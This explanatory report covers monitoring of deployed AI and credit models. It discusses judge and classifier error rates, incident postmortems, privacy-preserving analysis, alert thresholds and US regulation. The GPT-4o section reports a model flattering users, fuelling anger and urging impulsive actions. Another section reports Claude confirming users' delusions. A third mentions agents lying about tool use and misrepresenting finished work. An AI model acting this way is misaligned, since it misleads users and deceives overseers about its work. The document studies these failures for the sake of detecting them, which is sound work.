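The classifier's sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations it flags, is 0.90, and its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it does not flag, is 0.99. The estimated share of conversations that are harmful is therefore (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, or 1,000 in a million.

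For rare harms, the formula is reliable only if the organisation knows the error rates very precisely. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations but the organisation thought it flagged 1.1%, the formula would give a negative number. Even if people labelled 10,000 harmless conversations to measure this rate, the 95% interval for the number of harmful conversations would run from 0 to about 3,200.

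Reviewing a random sample of the flags gives a firmer minimum. If reviewers find 41 harmful conversations among 500 flags, the full set of flags contains about 890, with an interval of roughly 630 to 1,160. The number the classifier missed is harder to estimate. Even if reviewers found no harm in 1,000 unflagged conversations, the rest could still include about 3,000 harmful ones.

The formula works better for common problems, such as wrong answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its uncorrected scores overstate a chatbot's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understate it if the true figure is above 75%. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, provided the judge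 has scored a very large number of answers.

The judge's error rates may also change when the chatbot's model does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one set of judge error rates to several models without justification. Suppose 10% of answers are bad both before and after an update, and the judge always flags 5% of good answers. It catches 80% of the old model's bad answers but only 60% of the new model's, which are more fluent. With the old error rates, the corrected estimate would fall from 10% to 7.3%, even though the true rate had not changed.

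### The ordering chatbot's judge

Zhang, Wang and Lei compared automatic checks on the coffee chatbot with human review of the same conversations. In 100 test conversations, the check that decides whether the chatbot passes found no failures, while human review found 23 distinct defects. Recurring problems across the wider project included items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered and orders that failed to go through after the customer confirmed them.

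The judge had often described such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores in any case, and failed a conversation only if the software crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An organisation could find this kind of gap by planting a known fault and seeing whether an alert reaches anyone.

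The correction formula can't help here, because there is nothing to correct when a check never flags anything. The size of the gap may be unusual, though, because Zhang, Wang and Lei generated the conversations and deliberately included many difficult ones, and a single analyst identified the 23 defects. Human review is also imperfect. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged.

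### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

People may like answers that are bad for them, so users' ratings are a less simple measure of quality than they seem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

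OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

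Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. The company launched the update because of the positive user trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the release was premature and contrasts it with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

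The user trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn them. More users would have made the result more precise without fixing this.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

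It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates.

### Three faults in Claude

A chatbot can also get worse when nobody intended to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three technical faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

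| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 2 September |
| Bug in the software that chooses the next word | 25–26 August | Sometimes ignored the most likely word | 4 and 12 September |

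The first fault affected more requests after 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their next messages were then likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The third fault appeared when engineers removed an old workaround that had been hiding a deeper bug.

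Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model might normally get 90% right but only 70% on the wrong servers. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the average score by 0.16 percentage points, much less than the standard error of about 0.95 points. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points, which the test would probably detect if it ran on the live system at the right time.

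Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late that month as the complaints became more frequent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's server change. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

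Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system and build tools to investigate users' reports without weakening their privacy.

### Detecting a supplier's changes

A business that rents a model can't inspect the supplier's servers, but it can check whether the answers change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short prompts that a model answers with different first words on different tries, even with its randomness setting at zero. This happens when two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely choice. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one word appears every time.

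Researchers monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days, sending each up to five prompts three times a day. Eight services showed lasting changes. One supplier's public records confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one, but most of the other changes remain unexplained. The researchers chose inexpensive services, so the rate of change may differ for the best-known models.

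*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that suppliers typically offer fixed versions of their models, but outsiders rarely check whether these stay the same, because most methods cost too much. With the paper's method, even hourly checks would cost only about 50 cents a year per service.

Like a drift test on loan applications, this method detects change but doesn't show whether the change is harmful, so the business still has to rerun its own test questions. The method is also poorly suited to faults that affect few requests. At 15 queries a day, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would appear about once every eight days, and a single odd answer would look like chance.

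### Finding patterns with Clio

Classifiers and test questions cover problems that someone has anticipated. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to look for others. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio then discards clusters with too few conversations or users, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions.

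On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers, by comparing how often they flagged conversations in each cluster with how concerning a Claude model rated the cluster. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the strength of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

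Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove a problem is absent and isn't useful for finding rare events. Suppose it analyses a million conversations and discards clusters of fewer than 50. A harm that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would produce about 20 cases, so analysts would never see it as a separate cluster.

### Estimating distress and distorted beliefs

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of serious distress. The last column uses Platformer's calculation, based on 800 million weekly users.

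| Possible sign | Users in a week | Messages | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of these signs, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how often they occurred in real conversations. The categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress.

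Here too, when a harm is rare, even a low rate of false flags can distort the estimate. If 0.01% of messages truly show signs of psychosis or mania, wrongly flagging another 0.01% would double the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off between missed cases and false flags, but its post didn't include the error rates readers would need to correct the figures. OpenAI also warned that future estimates may not be comparable, because its definitions and methods will change.

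OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% in live use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller reduction, 39% to 52%. The two comparisons used different conversations and different older models, so one result can't be used to check the other.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude repeatedly confirmed some users' claims that governments or relatives were secretly watching them. In most of the patterns it identified, the problem grew over the conversation, so scoring replies one at a time could easily underestimate it.

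In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The true figure may be higher because users don't always tell the chatbot what they did afterward.

Claude assigned these ratings on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and over 95% were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test for a count of severe cases, because a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. An initial filter also removed about 10% of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the study's measures.

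Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. This supports the lesson of the GPT-4o update, although users choose which conversations to rate.

An average can hide where a problem is concentrated. According to a 2026 passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic used a classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people asked for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

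### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't read private chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested public chats as a substitute at OpenAI. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer models write a new final reply to each. A judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of problem, and the researchers compared the rates of these problems with estimated rates in real ChatGPT use.

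The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of three to four, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They are too imprecise to detect a doubling of harm, but they can help separate common problems from very rare ones. The real rates were also estimates, so this comparison would not reveal a mistake common to both measurements.

The method worked much worse for problems related to agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks). For six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger. WildChat consists mostly of short chats with no tools. A business whose chatbot can issue refunds or change bookings would therefore need test conversations that include those actions, and would also need to check what the chatbot did.

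### Privacy and detection

The details that make a conversation useful for finding harm can also identify the person who wrote it. Anthropic discards small clusters from Clio's ordinary reports but keeps them when it uses Clio to investigate safety problems. In those investigations, it also skips the final privacy check and can link results to individual accounts, so only a few authorised staff may see the results. The ordinary reports still carry some risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from them.

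Reading only the conversations that users report would protect privacy better, but a user who believes a chatbot's false claim is unlikely to report it. A bank could instead remove names and account numbers, let a few trained staff read flagged conversations and a small random sample, and delete the logs after a fixed period. If it deletes them too soon, it may be unable to find the people affected by a fault it discovers months later.

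Privacy agreements can also prevent a supplier from monitoring how its model is used. Anthropic excludes some organisations from Clio, including trusted customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from retaining their data. If a chatbot harms such an organisation's customers, the organisation may be the only one with the records needed to detect the harm.

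## What should happen after an alarm?

Suppose the invented lender's report for March shows that it approved 50% of applicants in the smaller group, down from 60% in February. The approval rate for everyone else stayed at 60%. The drop happened because a data supplier changed its coding of foreign employers on 1 March, as in the earlier example. Nobody at the lender knows this when the alert appears on 3 April.

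### One alert from start to finish

Staff first check that the drop is real. A 10-point gap is almost five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from a mistake in the report. Staff recount the decisions from the original records and confirm that the method for estimating who belongs to the group hasn't changed.

Next, they look for the cause. Daily figures show that approvals fell on 1 March and stayed low. This suggests a data or software fault, because a population rarely changes overnight. To test this, they recode the employers of February's applicants with the new codes and run the same model again. It refuses 60 of the 360 people it had approved, so the new codes are enough to explain the drop. If the cause had been riskier applicants, recoding February's applications would have changed few decisions.

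The lender then reruns every application since 1 March with the correct codes and lists each result that changes. By 8 April, it finds 76 wrongful refusals in the group. The list should also include people outside the group who work for foreign employers, and borrowers whose interest rate was too high.

To limit further harm, staff decide all applications from people with foreign employers until the repair is ready. Engineers correct the conversion and add a check that stops the model from scoring any employer code the software doesn't recognise.

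Compensation takes longer. The lender can offer the 76 people the loans they should have received. Someone who borrowed $5,000 elsewhere for a year at 30% interest, instead of at this lender's 18%, paid about $350 more. The lender can reimburse her. It can do much less for someone who lost her job because she couldn't pay to repair her car.

Each step depends on records that the lender kept before the alarm.

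| Step | What the lender must have kept |
|---|---|
| Confirm the drop | Every decision with its date, and the method for estimating group membership |
| Find the cause | The supplier's original data, and dated records of all software, model and supplier changes |
| Find the people affected | A working copy of each model version, with the cut-offs and prices in use each day |
| Limit further harm | A tested way to send selected applications to staff |
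| Repair | Past applications to test the repair on, including some with foreign employers |
| Compensate | Contact details, and the terms each person received or should have received |

The supplier's original data are easy to overlook, but if the software saves only the converted employer code, staff can't redo the conversion correctly. Records can also be scattered. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to log activity in systems whose parts run in different places.

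### Choosing a response

| Response | When it can help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | A recent update caused the harm | Faults that the update fixed come back |
| Move the cut-off | The model still ranks applicants well | Interest rates based on predicted risk stay wrong |
| Recalibrate | Predicted risks are too high or low in a consistent way | The lender adjusts to chance variation |
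| Retrain | The link between inputs and outcomes has changed | The new model learns from faulty or distorted records |
| Send cases to staff | The lender can identify the affected cases | Delays, inconsistent decisions and too much trust in the model |
| Stop the system | The harm is serious and the cause unknown | Everyone waits if no other process exists |

Rolling back to an earlier version is often the fastest option, but it wouldn't help here because the older model would receive the same wrong codes.

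Recalibrating and moving the cut-off can lead to the same approvals. In the earlier mild-recession example, every borrower's odds of default rose by a factor of 1.21, so an applicant with a predicted risk of 10.1% had an actual risk of about 12%. The lender could lower its cut-off from 12% to 10.1%, or correct the predictions and keep the cut-off at 12%. It would refuse the same people either way, but only recalibration would also correct its interest rates.

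Retraining is slower because the lender needs a year of outcomes from after the change. The lender's own decisions may also have altered those outcomes. Engineers often avoid retraining for urgent repairs. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) describes a model that failed to recognise the Egyptian president because people spell his name in many ways. Retraining would have meant relabelling the training data, so an engineer added a simple rule for his name. Such rules tend to accumulate. One engineer said removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might fail. Several engineers also kept an older or simpler model ready as a fallback.

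The time needed for human review depends on how precisely the lender can identify the affected cases. If 100 applicants a month have foreign employers and each file takes 15 minutes, staff need 25 hours. Stopping the model and reviewing all 10,000 applications by hand would take 2,500 hours. The harm from stopping a model depends on what it does. A benefits office can keep paying people if it turns off a model that flags them for fraud investigations, but families may go without money if it turns off the model that approves payments.

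### Testing the repair

In shadow running, the new version scores live applications while the old version, or staff, still make the decisions. This lets the lender see every case where the two versions disagree, before the new one affects anybody. All 600 monthly applicants from the smaller group go through both versions, so a repair that wrongly refused 60 of them would be easy to notice. But if only the new version would approve an applicant, shadow running can't show whether that person would repay.

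In a staged release, the new version decides a small share of cases first, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Many of the organisations in Shankar and Garcia's study released models this way, usually in one to four stages, and engineers personally checked the results before each step. A staged release limits the number of people a bad update can harm, but the early stages reveal little about small groups. If the new version handles 5% of applications for a month, it will decide only about 30 from the smaller group. The standard error of their approval rate is about 9 percentage points, so a 10-point drop could easily be chance.

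A champion-challenger comparison takes longer. The lender randomly assigns most applicants to the current model, the champion, and the rest to a possible replacement, the challenger. It then compares approvals, defaults and complaints. If the challenger gets 10% of applicants and would lower the default rate from 5% to 4%, the lender would need about six months of loans for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and another year to see how the last loans turn out. The method is therefore better for choosing between two sound models than for repairing a fault.

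### Setting the threshold

The lender can choose an alert threshold by comparing the costs of missed harm and false alarms. Suppose a fault lowers the smaller group's approval rate by 5 points in 5% of months, causing 30 wrongful refusals in each of those months. A false alarm costs $3,000 in staff time. The lender values the harm of each wrongful refusal at $1,000, so missing the fault for a month costs $30,000.

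expected monthly cost = 0.95 × chance of a false alarm × $3,000 + 0.05 × chance of a miss × $30,000

| Alert if the gap exceeds | False alarm in a normal month | Chance of missing the fault | Expected cost at $1,000 per refusal | Expected cost at $3,000 per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 17% | 8% | $590 | $820 |
| 3 points | 7% | 17% | $460 | $970 |
| 4 points | 3% | 32% | $550 | $1,500 |
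| 5 points | 1% | 50% | $770 | $2,270 |

A threshold of 3 points is cheapest if each wrongful refusal is counted as $1,000, and 2 points is cheapest if it is counted as $3,000. Choosing either dollar amount is as much a moral judgment as a financial one. The lender loses only about $90 in expected profit when it refuses someone with a 5% risk of default. Thirty such refusals cost it about $2,600, less than one investigation, so if it counted only its own losses, it would have little reason to look for this fault.

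The lender also has to guess how often faults occur, and it needs stricter thresholds if it monitors many groups and inputs.

### Who can stop the system?

The lender should set its thresholds before it sees the results. If managers decide what counts as serious only after seeing a 4-point gap, they can set the threshold at 5 and avoid acting. They have an incentive to do this because stopping a model immediately loses business, while the harm may still be uncertain and falls on other people.

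A written plan could require an investigation within two days if the gap exceeds 3 points, and same-day human review of all refusals in the group if it exceeds 8. It should name someone who can stop automatic refusals without asking the sales department, and a deputy. Neither should earn a bonus based on the number of loans. The lender should also practise stopping the system, since an untested switch may not work.

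Many organisations seem to lack such a plan. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" ISACA (2026), a professional association, surveyed more than 3,400 people who work in IT auditing, security and related fields. Of these, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% said they could do so within an hour, and 20% didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Some of those organisations may have a process that the respondent hadn't heard of, but that would also be a problem in an emergency.

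Responsibility is often divided. At the invented lender, one team may manage the contract with the data supplier, another the software that converts the data, a third the model and a fourth the comparison between groups. Each could find nothing wrong with its own part. In the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, the most common difficulties were tracing a fault to its origin (31 sources) and unclear responsibilities or missing skills (30). None described monitoring the whole system, from incoming data to the final use of the model's output. One named person should therefore be responsible for each alert until it is resolved.

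Suppliers make this harder. Workshop participants complained that they couldn't see how outside companies' applications used their data. A lender that rents its model may not be able to restore an earlier version if the supplier has withdrawn it. The lender's contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes, provide access to the relevant logs, and keep the previous version available for a fixed period. Advance notice of the new employer codes could have prevented all 76 refusals.

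### Alert fatigue and slow repairs

Staff who receive too many false alarms may start ignoring all alarms. False alarms were the most commonly discussed difficulty in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an early version of Shankar and Garcia's interview study. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Another said the hard part was choosing the values that trigger an alert, because "no one knows how" to set them. Engineers sometimes couldn't interpret the values their predecessors had chosen.

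One company was building a second model to hide the kinds of alert that engineers usually ignored. This would reduce the noise, but it could hide a serious fault that triggered a usually harmless alert. Engineers also had more reported bugs than they could fix. One engineer looked into them only after seeing "systematic mistakes for a large number of customers", so sixty wrongful refusals among 10,000 applications might never be investigated.

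Newer evidence suggests that these problems persist. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 77% of whom monitored their live systems. Some complained of alert fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds. About 60% said they usually found and fixed a problem within two days, while about 40% needed from three days to more than a week. These times probably understate how long it takes to find and fix harm to people, because respondents could report only on problems they had found. Many of those problems, such as slow responses and overloaded servers, are also much easier to notice than wrongful refusals.

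Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* found that only 48% of respondents said their organisation monitored AI in production, 54% said it had a plan for responding to AI incidents, and 16% said it had tools for reporting them. The survey had 351 participants, recruited partly through the newsletters of Gradient Flow and the survey's sponsor, Pacific AI. Many of their organisations had no generative AI in production yet, so the 48% doesn't mean that half of live systems go unmonitored. The questions about plans allowed only yes or no, and a one-page document would count as a yes.

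### The cost of Upstart's caution

Responding to a warning can itself cause harm. In the summer of 2025, Upstart's model cut approvals and raised interest rates, partly in response to a rise in the company's own index of economic conditions, which later fell back. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), executives saw no material deterioration in consumer credit. Revenue from fees was about $259 million, roughly 6% less than the company had expected, mainly because the model had tightened lending. American Banker reports that lending came to about $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and that the share price fell 14.8%.

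Chief technology officer Paul Gu said the tightening came partly from real economic volatility and partly from the model's design and "sampling variance", or chance variation in its data. He expected changes to the calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings. His explanation is consistent with the company's statement that the system had behaved as designed, because the design itself could make the model too sensitive to noise.

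The invented lender could have the same problem if it adjusted its risk estimates every month to match early defaults. Chance typically moves the number of defaults in a cohort's first four months by about 13%. After one unlucky month, the lender would estimate the risk of an applicant whose true risk is 11% at 12.4% and refuse her a loan. If it averaged three cohorts, the typical error would fall to about 7%, and it would estimate her risk at 11.8%, just low enough for a loan. But it would then respond more slowly to a real recession.

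It is unclear how much of Upstart's tightening was a mistake. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that it "knowingly" calibrated the model to be more conservative, so some of the caution was deliberate. In April 2026, an investor sued, alleging that the model was too conservative and had overreacted. It was at least the second such suit over Upstart's risk models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). Because the suit concerns what the company told investors, it wouldn't establish how many applicants should have received loans.

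Chief executive Dave Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, because his company's model later returned to normal. That is reasonable for investors, who lose some income but avoid bad loans. But an applicant whom the model wrongly refused in August benefits from an October correction only if she applies again. A lender could rescore the summer's refused applicants with the corrected model and invite back those it would now approve.

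## What monitoring does the law require?

As of December 2026, US federal law has no general rule that makes a private lender check whether its model wrongly refuses people. Bank regulators publish guidance on monitoring, but banks can depart from it without penalty. An EU law will require credit models to be monitored from December 2027. UK lenders already have to monitor what happens to their customers, whether or not they use AI.

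### US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version, SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

SR 26-2 describes two checks similar to those in earlier sections. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. If errors keep exceeding the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Both checks apply to models bought from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

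The guidance sets no thresholds or reporting schedule of its own, and it lets the form of outcomes analysis depend on "data availability". A bank could therefore follow it carefully without learning anything about the applicants it refused.

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with unusually complex models. The invented lender is far below that size. If it makes 72,000 five-year loans a year, each for $10,000, it holds less than $3.6 billion in loans. The guidance doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks.

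SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. It still covers ordinary credit-scoring models, including those that use machine learning. It does not cover simple fixed rules, so a bank using a system like Michigan's MiDAS might not have to treat it as a model.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe banking practice. An opinion article in American Banker questions whether calling the document "guidance" makes much difference. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule although regulators had issued it as guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking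 banks about their models, and criticises regulators for excluding newer AI without providing a replacement.

However, examiners now have less room to press such questions. In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC adopted standards that direct them towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The standards also limit reviews of past conduct, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). If a bank never compares approval rates between groups, examiners might now see only a documentation problem.

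The New York Attorney General and 15 other attorneys general had opposed the proposal, warning that it would narrow oversight during financial disruption. In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Whose losses count?

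SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. SR 26-2 changes this to "adverse financial consequences". The new phrase seems to refer mainly to the bank's losses, because the guidance's examples include financial loss and errors in financial statements, and it suggests measuring a model's importance by the size of the portfolio it affects. However, it doesn't specify whose finances it means, and a wrongly refused applicant can also lose money.

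The 60 wrongful refusals a month cost the lender only about $5,250 in expected profit, which a large bank would hardly notice. If all 60 people borrowed elsewhere on the terms in the earlier compensation example, they would pay about $21,000 more in interest.

Harm to applicants can still count indirectly, because a bank that breaks the law may have to pay fines or compensation. Which harms the definition covers therefore depends on which are illegal. Banks now have less guidance on this than before, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance.

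### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. It covers ordinary business uses, including credit decisions and customer service, but the OCC notes that it is more applicable to generative and agentic AI because SR 26-2 already covers other models. The framework is therefore more relevant to a bank's chatbot than to its credit-scoring model, and fills part of the gap left in April.

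The OCC framework's section on performance monitoring suggests that a bank match its measures, alert thresholds and reporting to the possible consequences of a failure, the system's independence, and how much its behaviour varies. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Tracking rare events is useful because a chatbot with a good average score can still give a few customers dangerous answers. The framework also suggests considering the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed, a broader view of harm than the one in SR 26-2.

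However, these are all things a bank "may" do. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and says the framework creates no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the OCC's AI framework for banks, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It argued that the framework ignores the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. It also said the framework does not make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

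When it issued the framework, the OCC explained that AI can create or increase risks that banks already manage, such as credit, operational and compliance risk, so examiners should treat it within those categories. The agency called its approach technology-neutral and said banks must still follow the law. This is reasonable in principle, since a wrongful refusal harms an applicant equally whether it comes from an AI model or a simple scorecard.

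The objection about inconsistency has some basis. The framework doesn't require banks to define a separate AI risk appetite (how much AI risk they are willing to accept), but it suggests that boards may establish one. The two statements are compatible but not clear. On fair lending, Better Markets is right that the framework leaves a lot to banks, but US law already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. An applicant could use those reasons to correct a wrong income figure, but she couldn't learn from them that the model refuses people like her more often.

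### Unequal effects under US law

In legal terms, a neutral rule or model has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. For decades, federal regulators treated disparate impact as a possible violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending. Lenders therefore had a legal reason to compare outcomes across groups even when they did not suspect deliberate bias.

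The federal position has reversed. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give disparate impact less priority, and in July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

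The CFPB bases its rule on the wording of the Act. Laws on housing and age discrimination contain phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable", which the Supreme Court has read as covering effects as well as intentions. The Act has no such phrase. The National Association of Consumer Advocates replied in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the CFPB had failed to examine the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, according to Husch Blackwell.

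A regulation can't change the Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes a case in Washington, D.C., that seeks to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed another suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second suit against the rule. Neither case had produced a reported ruling by early December.

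Even if the plaintiffs win, the Act protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule before a court struck it down. This may make it hard to hold lenders responsible for unequal effects that occur before the ruling.

Home loans are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015, and the CFPB's rule doesn't change that law. States can also enforce their own laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. Massachusetts used its enforcement powers in the Earnest settlement.

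Whether the invented lender is liable depends on the state. The coding error that leads it to refuse recent immigrants more often is not deliberate, so the CFPB would no longer treat the unequal effect as a violation, but a state attorney general still might. Monitoring can also make a federal case against the lender slightly easier. If the lender finds the gap and decides to do nothing, that decision could become evidence of intent, although knowing about a gap doesn't prove intent. A lender worried only about federal enforcement might therefore prefer not to monitor for such gaps.

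### The EU's duty to monitor

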